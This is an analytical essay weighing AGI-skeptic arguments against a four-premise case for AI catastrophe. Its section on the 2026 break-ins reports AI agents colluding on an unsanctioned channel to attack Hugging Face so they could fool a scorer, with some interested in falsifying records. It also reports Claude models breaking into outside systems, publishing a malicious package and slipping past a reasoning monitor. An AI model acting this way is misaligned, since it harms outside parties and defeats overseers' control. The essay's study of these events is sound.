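1. (Capability) Developers will build systems that can carry out long, complicated plans in areas that matter for power, such as computer security, scientific research and persuasion, at least as well as skilled people.
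2. (Goals) Some of these systems will pursue ends that their developers and users did not intend.
3. (Power) Those systems will have, or be able to get, enough access to computers, money, equipment or people to do enormous damage.
4. (Control) People will not notice or stop them in time.

A machine that can't fold laundry and needs far more practice than a child to learn a new game could still satisfy the first premise.

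Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe (0.5⁴). Someone who gives each premise 80 percent ends up with 41 percent. So moderate disagreement about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

This covers only one route to disaster, however. The second premise is unnecessary if a person supplies the harmful goal, as a terrorist or a government might. The fourth doesn't require a machine to take charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If AI systems knocked out a country's banks, hospitals and power supply in the same week, neither people nor the AI systems would be in control. Many critics concentrate on MIRI's prediction that everyone will die, but an AI system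 that could kill a million people would be enough to refute the strong danger claim.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

The best-known attempt to show that such machines are impossible is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument of the first, published in 2022, that an AI able to equal or exceed human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". Smith's university, the University at Buffalo, presented the book as an answer to Elon Musk, who had said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. According to its announcement, *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), this would not happen, "not by 2025, not ever!"

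The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system. Its many parts keep affecting one another and respond to their surroundings, rather as the weather does.
2. Nobody can construct a complete mathematical model of a system like that.
3. A computer can run only mathematical models, so it could match human intelligence only by running a complete model of the system that produces it.
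4. Therefore no computer will ever match human intelligence.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, disputes the second step. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show only that a perfect model is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could succeed. This seems right, and it means Landgrebe and Smith have not supported their "never," because nobody knows what mathematics people will have in a century.

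The third step is weaker still. A machine can match a human ability without copying the brain that produces it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain, and none of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 came from simulating a mathematician's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these are separate skills and that the full range of human intelligence is another matter. That may be true, but then their conclusion applies only to a machine that equals people in everything, and the safety argument doesn't depend on such a machine.

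The book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, but its argument supports that conclusion only if we also assume that nothing less intelligent than a person could be a grave danger. That is false of viruses, and it is hard to see why it would be true of software. Even if van Rooij and colleagues repaired their proof that human-like cognition is intractable, they would need the same assumption to show that AI is not a grave danger.

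### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In their view, humans compete for status and territory because they evolved among rivals, whereas a machine has only the goals its designers give it. This argument applies even if highly capable machines are possible.

Safety advocates agree that a very capable machine need not want power. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is true, such a machine need not care about people either, so the thesis is reassuring only if designers can choose good goals and reliably give them to the machine.

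Advocates also argue that a machine could seek power without valuing it. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine will usually achieve its final goal better, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, keeps the goal and has more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Pinker's point about ambition, though correct, therefore does not remove the danger. LeCun's remedy is to build limits on what a machine may do into its objectives. That might work, but the argument then depends on how well engineers can write and install those limits, rather than on the nature of intelligence.

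Other public optimists make several different arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers on both sides have said about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Three speakers argued that an AI's indifference or curiosity would protect humanity. In one chain, a superintelligence would be so far beyond people that it would have no reason to fight over human concerns. But an indifferent AI could still harm people while pursuing other goals, as a building company harms newts when it drains their pond.

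Two speakers made a better argument, that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. It depends on defensive systems being at least as smart as any attacker, and computer security already works a little like that. But an equally smart defender could still lose, because it has to close every serious hole and an attacker needs to find only one.

### Do the premises use "intelligence" in two senses?

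The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the standard argument for extinction by AI is invalid. They reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but say that the two are true only in different senses of "intelligence", so the conclusion doesn't follow.

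They say the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning an intelligence like ours but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that somebody else has set. They then test whether either sense could work in both premises.

- General intelligence in both: an intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain would also exceed them at thinking about what is worth doing. A person brought up to count grains of sand can ask whether that is a sensible way to live, so a superintelligence could too. The claim that any goal can go with any intelligence then looks doubtful.
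- Instrumental intelligence in both: chess programs have this in abundance and threaten nobody, because they never consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous chess program would have to realize that it needs electricity and that its opponent is a person it could bribe. But a program that can widen its view that far should be able to widen it further, and ask whether winning matters.

They compare this with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle. They list thoughts that an imaginary super-program for Go would supposedly have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts that it would supposedly never reach, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They call the line between the two lists arbitrary.

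Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent program could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad without accepting that it is. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false, other things being equal.

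A program considering a new goal can judge it only by its present goal. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and carrying on as before will nearly always lead to more. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine captures the paperclip maker. The stronger machine offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if its captive takes up ecology, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

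Häggström concedes that this reasoning would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, and he admits that his defense is slightly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. But he needs only some probability that the Tall Order is false. Someone who thinks it 30 percent likely to be true, and who would otherwise put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, should lower their estimate to about 7 percent.

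Even the Tall Order might not save us, depending on what objective morality requires. Bostrom has considered the possibility that it requires as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral machine might then replace human brains with something that uses matter more efficiently to produce pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves write that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

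Müller and Cannon are right that the standard argument assumes a machine could think broadly about means while hardly thinking about its ends, or could think about its ends and still keep them. Defining intelligence a certain way does not guarantee that such a machine is possible. But to establish that a superintelligence would be safe, they would need to show that reflection reliably leads to goals that are good for people. Human beings are the only example so far, and thoughtful ones have reached very different conclusions, some of them monstrous.

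They also say that "highly capable instrumental AI" could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this may amount to a catastrophic risk. They add that they could be wrong and that the risk of extinction deserves investigation. So somebody who accepts everything they say can also accept the four premises above.

### Control, slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually over a long period, as part of a wider case that people can keep it under control. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They call superintelligence "incoherent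 as usually conceptualized" and expect that, in a world with advanced AI, more and more of people's work will consist of controlling it. They describe this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their confidence on how organizations adopt technology. They argue that an AI system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones, and that a system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense will fail at that stage. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a system does great harm by pursuing unintended goals, as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm from any source. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make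 matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, disputes six of their theses. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the ideas that control is sufficient without alignment and that a class of risks can be set aside as speculative. Alignment means that a system's own behavior matches what people intend, and control means containing the system whether or not it does. The two sides disagree about control largely because they disagree about what a trial period can reveal. A trial will expose a clumsy system, but it may miss one that can tell when it is being tested or that has learned to score well without doing the work.

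Slow adoption is also a weak defense against people who want to do harm, as the stolen password example suggests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the speed of diffusion is the wrong question and treats biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has since become harder to mistake for complacency. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit research group called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains the group's outlook with a chart. It plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects, such as clinical trials, regulation and professional habits. The chart places many AI chief executives in the same corner as some of the industry's strongest critics, because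 both groups think the capability of the machines will decide everything. The three researchers place themselves among those who take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, AI could not yet do this, and expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

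Narayanan and Kapoor favor a broad set of defenses against AI's dangers, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defenses and say it must become central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Their proposal for containing the danger implies that much of the containment does not exist yet, so anyone who cites them as evidence that AI is already under control has misread them.

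The gap they see between verifiable and open-ended tasks is not reassuring either. Success at hacking is easy to verify, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't, so by their own reasoning it should be among the abilities that improve quickly.

### Skeptics who assert the danger

Some of the most quotable reassurance addresses only extinction. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with the words "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who stayed put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. The journalist Carl Franzen responded with *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). His larger worry is that some people will use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". This position drops the premise about unintended goals but keeps the others.

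Marcus has argued for years that scaling will not produce AGI, but he thinks that AI short of AGI might still cause a catastrophe. After he signed an open letter of concern about AI from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, colleagues asked whether he had changed his mind. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he answered that he had not, and that he still thought large language models had little to do with AGI. His immediate worry was what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has many users and growing access to the outside world. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", he wrote, and power often comes down to access. He gave the example of an idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world. He thought that terrorists using language models might conceivably set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He said that nobody knew how likely this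 was, only that the chance was not zero.

CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports Marcus telling AFP that he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He was more troubled that companies were building systems they could not control very well. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports him saying that nobody can really align language models. Marcus sees the failings of current methods as a source of danger, so the method claim does not reassure him. More reliable systems would remove part of this worry, but people would also give them more access.

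"The real issue is control", Marcus wrote in 2023. Three of the optimists in *Why They Disagree* also think the risk depends on control rather than intelligence, but they conclude that humans can keep control and so avoid disaster. Marcus thinks humans do not have much control even now.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and leading AI-ethics critic, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that nobody can test a system for safety if it is supposed to do anything for anyone. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it must carry, in what weather and for how long, so they can say what would count as failure. A system meant to do everything has no such specification. On this view, the vagueness of "AGI" is itself a reason for alarm, and researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

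People also have general abilities, and societies license them for particular jobs, testing pilots only on flying, for example. These narrow tests work partly because examiners are human themselves and have long experience of how people go wrong. A new AI model, however, may not fail in the same ways as the last one. Testing each use separately would still help, provided that the system could not act outside that use.

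Such gaps in testing matter more at scale. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk, and that understanding the limits of alignment does not depend on reaching AGI. If a system does something harmful once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will almost certainly miss it, but a system handling a billion tasks a day will do it about a thousand times a day.

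### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and had unintentionally given some of them tasks with no solution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned channel. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. The three spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment, and allowed the company to redact non-public information.

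Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. Anthropic published its assessment of the incidents in September.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Number involved | About 700 in the attack | One at a time, in seven runs |
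| Apparent purpose | To learn how the automated scorer worked and fool it | To complete the assigned exercise |
| Cooperation | Extensive | None |
| Attempts to hide evidence | At least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in falsifying their records | None found |

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that description. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted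 the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about the harm.

Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* treats the OpenAI case as a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Haldar would like accounts of it to read more like an air-crash report and less like a story about excited agents, which is sensible advice about language. Better isolation would probably have prevented all of these break-ins, as Anthropic says of its own. But the agents and the isolation can both be at fault. Faulty isolation is one way for control to fail, so Haldar's diagnosis is consistent with the fourth premise of the safety argument.

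LeCun and Pinker can point out that no agent in these incidents showed any wish to rule. The agents were trying to pass a test, and hundreds of them attacked a company in the attempt, as one would expect from the instrumental convergence thesis. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that could look beyond its immediate task would not question its goal. OpenAI's agents looked well beyond their task, to the scorer and then to a company that might hold clues about it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. These agents were not superintelligences, and what a model writes may not reveal what drives it, but their behavior looks very much like moral insight without the motive to act on it.

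The probation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe did not work well either. These systems did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them for the work in question or any institution had time to slow them down. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Gebru and Torres would expect this kind of gap.

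None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and they are poor evidence about extinction. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked its three main incidents. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad, although only 9.2 million of them showed signs of internet access. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models.

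Neither company's incidents showed any sign of a lasting plan. The agents pursued narrow aims for hours or days, whereas the worst scenarios require a system that pursues an unintended goal for much longer and gains power as it goes. But people had little control over these agents. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. The attack on Hugging Face died down on July 12 largely because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs and the others had found little that helped them fool the scorer.

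## Which denials go together, and who holds them

Marcus doubts current AI methods and thinks they could contribute to a catastrophe. LeCun also doubts them but thinks builders can keep AI under control. Both count as AGI skeptics, but they disagree about the danger, the question that matters most to safety advocates. More such combinations are logically possible than either side's stereotypes of the other suggest.

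### What follows from what

Someone who holds the strong concept claim cannot also say that AGI is impossible or far off. A critic who wants to make a forecast must instead describe something specific, such as software that can do any office job for less than a worker's wage, and defend a date for that.

The weak concept claim, that the word has several meanings, is easier to combine with a denial of the timeline, because a critic can say that AGI is far off under every meaning. But the critic then needs a separate argument for each one. For example, evidence that models need far more practice than people is relevant to Chollet's definition but hardly to OpenAI's.

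A critic who dismisses the warning that AGI will kill everyone on the grounds that AGI is a meaningless concept can't also reassure people that AGI won't kill everyone, since both claims rely on that concept.

Rejecting the concept of AGI gives no support to denying the danger, because people can describe the danger as a list of abilities instead, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI".

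The method claim supports the timeline claim only if new methods come slowly. Suppose that AGI, on some agreed definition, needs two more ideas as large as the use of reinforcement learning on language models. If researchers find one such idea every four years, the wait is eight years, and if they find one every fifteen, it is thirty. The method claim is true in both cases. A long wait also doesn't imply that scaling fails, since someone can expect scaling to work and still expect building enough chips and power stations to take decades.

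The method and timeline claims support the danger claim at most for the period they cover. If AGI is thirty years away and no weaker system could cause a catastrophe, people are safe from AI catastrophes for those thirty years, but not necessarily afterward. Even that conclusion depends on weaker systems being unable to cause a catastrophe, an assumption Marcus rejects.

Anyone who holds that no AI could ever do catastrophic harm must also hold that nobody will ever build a machine that matches skilled people at everything. Skilled people have built nuclear weapons, and some could probably engineer a dangerous pathogen, so a machine that matched them could also cause a catastrophe if it had the same equipment. Landgrebe and Smith argue the reverse, that no AI could do catastrophic harm because nobody will ever build such a machine, but that conclusion does not follow.

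### Bender and Hanna: the word as a sales device

Bender's octopus argument concerns what a system can learn from text, while her recent work with the sociologist Alex Hanna is more about what people call such systems. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that "AGI" lacks a precise meaning and does not refer to any particular imminent technology. In their view, people use the term to attract money and avoid accountability. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no one-sentence definition of AGI, and that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. The most definite test of AGI they mention is the profit figure in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

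Hanna and Bender focus mainly on what people use the promise of AGI to justify. They argue that it makes a program that is only good at predicting words seem able to do socially important work. Former Google head Eric Schmidt has said that nobody should worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also call the promise a cover for abandoning the social contract. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicts that AI will "crash wages" while making goods almost free, and Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for everyone. Hanna and Bender connect such promises to the Stargate data-center program and to the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

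Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the argument to the older term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues coined in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. She argues that the term was marketing even then, because it grouped a mixed list of problems and distanced the project from Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics. In her view, people still use it to group programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and chat, which creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly, when each system was built for its purpose.

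Much of this history is right, but it is weak evidence about what machines can do. A term coined to win a grant can still name something real, and two items on McCarthy's list, programming languages and neural networks, became very important. The point about separate systems was also much stronger ten years ago. A protein program is still specialized, but a single language model can now translate, write software and work on proofs, and people who see it do all three are not being misled by a label.

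Other writers have extended the argument to warnings of extinction. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn that their product could end humanity also imply that it deserves a massive share of society's resources. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. Sinha wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, and days after President Trump told the United Nations that he preferred the name "super intelligence".

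This explains why a chief executive might warn of extinction, but not why an employee would resign over it. A warning can also be both profitable and true, as when drug companies tell people that high blood pressure is dangerous.

Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) wrote *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* for readers frightened by September's headlines. It quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of one coin. Bender and Hanna claim that both believe AI development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and, if people make the right choices, beneficial. That may be true of some company founders, but it does not fit people who campaign for a ban, since they must think AI development can be stopped.

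The coin passage also gives no reason to think that AI will not be powerful. Bender's reason comes from her work on language. In a 2021 paper, she, Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that produce fluent text without knowing what it refers to. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay from early 2026, largely blames the paper for the popular view that chatbots are just autocomplete. It also criticizes Bender's habit of replacing "AI" with names such as "mathy maths" to show how silly the claims about it are. "Does the mathy maths understand?" sounds ridiculous, but "Can the mathy maths help us make better decisions?" is a sensible question, and the answer is almost certainly yes.

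### Salvaggio: the danger of believing in AGI

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper against making AGI the goal of AI research, regards the people who warn about AGI as well-meaning experts who aren't selling anything. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) compares attending their conferences to attending a service of somebody else's faith, and argues that this faith is itself dangerous.

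People who hear that today's systems are six to ten years from superhuman intelligence will assume that the systems are already robust enough for modest jobs, and will trust brittle software with decisions it can't make well. Salvaggio counts belief in AGI among AGI's biggest risks because this would happen whether or not anyone ever built it. Salvaggio thinks that people trust a system less when an engineer describes a malfunction as a fault in a program. Describing it as the behavior of a deceptive machine makes the problem worse, in Salvaggio's view, because it keeps up the impression of a mind at work and hides the role of the company that chose the system's goals.

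Salvaggio would rather people at these conferences discussed the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose unsafe design led manufacturers to change how they built cars. But they treat talk of corporate power as political and talk of "safety" as neutral. So they argue for laws to stop AGI from controlling society and avoid asking how AI companies might control it.

Salvaggio does not claim that the concept is beyond repair. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, interviewed Salvaggio and two co-authors of the 2025 paper. Salvaggio said that vagueness is useful to developers, who can present any result as a step towards AGI, and that the term "deserves to be clearly specified", which implies that it could be. Blili-Hamelin said in the same interview that many accounts of AGI had turned out to be surprisingly thoughtful.

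The part about misplaced trust is plausible, though Salvaggio offers no measurement of it. The part about deceptive machines is harder to accept. A bank manager who thinks a program may be scheming is unlikely to give it control of the accounts, and people who use such language generally want to restrict the systems they describe. Critics also often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, but Morris (2026), in *VET*, cites 2025 research by Hoes and Gilardi which found that stories about AI doom made people more afraid of extinction without making them less concerned about other risks.

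Salvaggio calls the technology "hopelessly stupid", an opinion that comes partly from making art out of its glitches. Someone who looks for failures will find them, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 showed that a system that fails in silly ways can also do difficult things.

### Torres: a critic who takes extinction seriously

Émile P. Torres is one of the harshest critics of the movement that warns about AI. With Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideologies they see behind the race to build AGI: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres also thinks that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but has changed position on this more than once.

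*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres 2017) answered Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had argued that AI was not an existential threat. *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* (Torres 2019) warned that human annihilation could be the default outcome if nobody solved the "control problem" before the first AGI. Torres then published an opinion piece in the Washington Post on August 31, 2022 (Nelson 2022, *Could Artificial Intelligence Extinguish Mankind?*). *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* (Tangermann) summarizes its main example, in which a superintelligence ordered to establish world peace launches every nuclear weapon because without people there can be no war. Torres wanted research to slow down or pause, by government order if necessary.

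Ten months later Torres had changed position. *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, published in Truthdig in June 2023, objects that nobody has plausibly explained how an AGI could kill every human being. Torres finds several scenarios from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, unconvincing, including swarms of mosquito-like robots and a virus that makes its victims suggestible. Torres then considers two replies to the objection.

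- A superintelligence would have technology that looks like magic to us, so our failure to imagine its methods proves nothing. Torres answers that once magic is allowed, anything goes. Perhaps the machine destroys us by means we can't understand, and perhaps it spares us for reasons we can't understand.
- Extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters. Torres answers that this would also give you a reason never to sneeze again, if somebody warned you that your next sneeze would blow up the universe.

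The answer about sneezing works against arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, but many people who worry about AI think the probability is at least several percent. The answer about magic is less successful. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say which moves will beat them, but can confidently predict that they will lose. But this comparison assumes that the machine is trying to win, and Torres also questioned whether human reasoning can establish that. In January 2024, Torres was still urging people not to panic over a report that put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Émile Torres weighs in on superhuman AI panic* (2024).

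The most recent statement is Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, which responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Torres agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, but thinks nobody is close to building one. Torres describes the danger by listing the system's abilities to outmaneuver people in every important way, process information much faster than they can, and solve problems too complex for them to understand. The essay compares humanity's likely fate to that of an ant colony in the path of a new road. By the standard Torres set in 2023, this still doesn't explain how everyone would die, and Torres doesn't say whether that objection still stands.

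Torres disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares over whether people should ever build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want to wait until somebody can build it safely. Torres thinks nobody ever will, and endorses Yampolskiy's comparison between a permanently safe, self-improving AI and a perpetual motion machine. But no known law rules out lasting control the way physics rules out perpetual motion. The comparison is strongest if the yearly risk never falls. A constant 0.1 percent chance of losing control each year adds up to about 63 percent over a thousand years. If the chance started at 0.1 percent and halved every year, the total would never exceed 0.2 percent.

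Torres also believes that Yudkowsky and Soares want digital "posthumans" to replace our species, so that success would cause human extinction just as failure would. Torres therefore calls for a permanent ban, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, though they are among the most alarmed members of the safety movement that Torres criticizes.

### Sorting the critics

Morris, whose group at Google DeepMind produced the levels of AGI, has proposed a way to sort such opinions. VET stands for valence (whether a speaker presents AI as good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it improves, spreads and changes society). From these she derives four common narratives:

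| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Two settings for each of the three dimensions would give eight combinations, but Morris's grid has only four boxes because she merges effectiveness and trajectory into a single axis. She does this for simplicity, since the two usually go together, and says that Normalcy is an exception. Torres is another, because a superintelligence that is deadly but far off is negative, strong and slow, and the grid has no box for that combination.

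The people in the Denial box disagree about a good deal. Morris puts Marcus there with Bender and Hanna, though she notes that he objects only to the current technical approach. She writes that he "therefore" assumes slow progress, but that conclusion also depends on how quickly new methods arrive. The label also suggests that someone sees little danger, yet Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 while insisting that there are many real risks.

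Morris cites a 2024 work by Narayanan and Kapoor as an example of Denial and uses their 2025 essay to represent Normalcy. She says Normalcy assumes relatively slow technical progress, but Kapoor and colleagues have since said they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their thesis never depended on weak models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers who had accepted it because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might not understand it.

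Gebru is the hardest to place. Her clearest statement on AGI is the argument she made with Torres that nobody can test an all-purpose system for safety. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, names her with Bender and van Rooij among scientists who faced more online abuse around the time OpenAI declared the AGI era, but facing the same attackers does not mean they hold the same opinions.

Considering the four claims separately is more accurate. "Not addressed" applies to the work named in the cell, and "weak" and "strong" refer to the two versions of each claim.

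| | Concept | Method | Timeline | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | Asserted, strong: Bender | Asserted by Bender, for training on text alone: Bender and Koller | Not addressed, beyond denying that the word names anything imminent: Hanna and Bender | Weak version asserted, for autonomous AI: Bender and colleagues |
| Gebru | Asserted, weak: Gebru and Torres on testing | Not addressed, though she co-wrote the "parrots" paper: Transformer | Not addressed: Gebru and Torres on testing | Weak version rejected: Gebru and Torres on testing |
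| Torres | Asserted, weak, for AGI: Gebru and Torres on testing. Rejected for superintelligence: Truthdig | Not addressed: Truthdig | Asserted, for superintelligence: Truthdig | Rejected: Truthdig |
| LeCun | Asserted: Goldfeder and colleagues | Asserted, strong: his 2022 paper on machine intelligence | Not addressed: his 2022 paper | Weak version asserted: his argument that designers choose a machine's goals |
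| Marcus | Rejected: Hendrycks and colleagues, of whom he is one | Asserted: Morris | Asserted only as slow progress: Morris | Rejected: his 2023 essay on AI risk |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Asserted, weak: their Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Not addressed: Kapoor and colleagues | Not addressed, since they forecast slow effects and give no date for AGI: Kapoor and colleagues | Strong version rejected, weak asserted: their Knight First Amendment Institute essay |
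| Salvaggio | Asserted, weak: Hendrix | Asserted only as a lack of evidence for scaling: Salvaggio | Asserted only as doubt about near dates: Salvaggio | Weak version asserted, for superhuman AI: Salvaggio |

Nobody in the table asserts the strong danger claim. Everyone except Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI, asserts the concept claim in some form. Many people mean the timeline claim when they call somebody an AGI skeptic, but only Torres, who wants a permanent ban, plainly asserts it.

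### Can AI be both fake and threatening?

Transformer's essay accuses left-wing critics of inconsistency for saying both that AI doesn't work and that it will ruin people's working lives. Its main example is the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" but also says that bosses are firing productive workers en masse and replacing them with "janky AI". Another is Bender and Hanna's line that AI will not replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier". Morris also sees an apparent conflict in many Denial narratives, which describe AI as ineffective yet express fear that people will adopt it too quickly.

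The essay also compares the critics to people who deny climate change. Carbon dioxide matters because of how it absorbs heat, even though 0.04 percent of the atmosphere sounds like too little to matter. Likewise, "it only predicts the next word" describes a mechanism without settling what the mechanism can do. The essay also argues that calling AI fake is politically harmful, because it implies that nobody needs to regulate AI or prepare for it and that exposing the myth is enough.

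Some of the inconsistency is only apparent, because the essay treats "the left" as a single speaker while quoting magazines, a podcast host and social media posts. It concedes that politicians such as Bernie Sanders take AI seriously. *The Nation*, which the essay quotes comparing a chatbot's knowledge to a calculator's, has since published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

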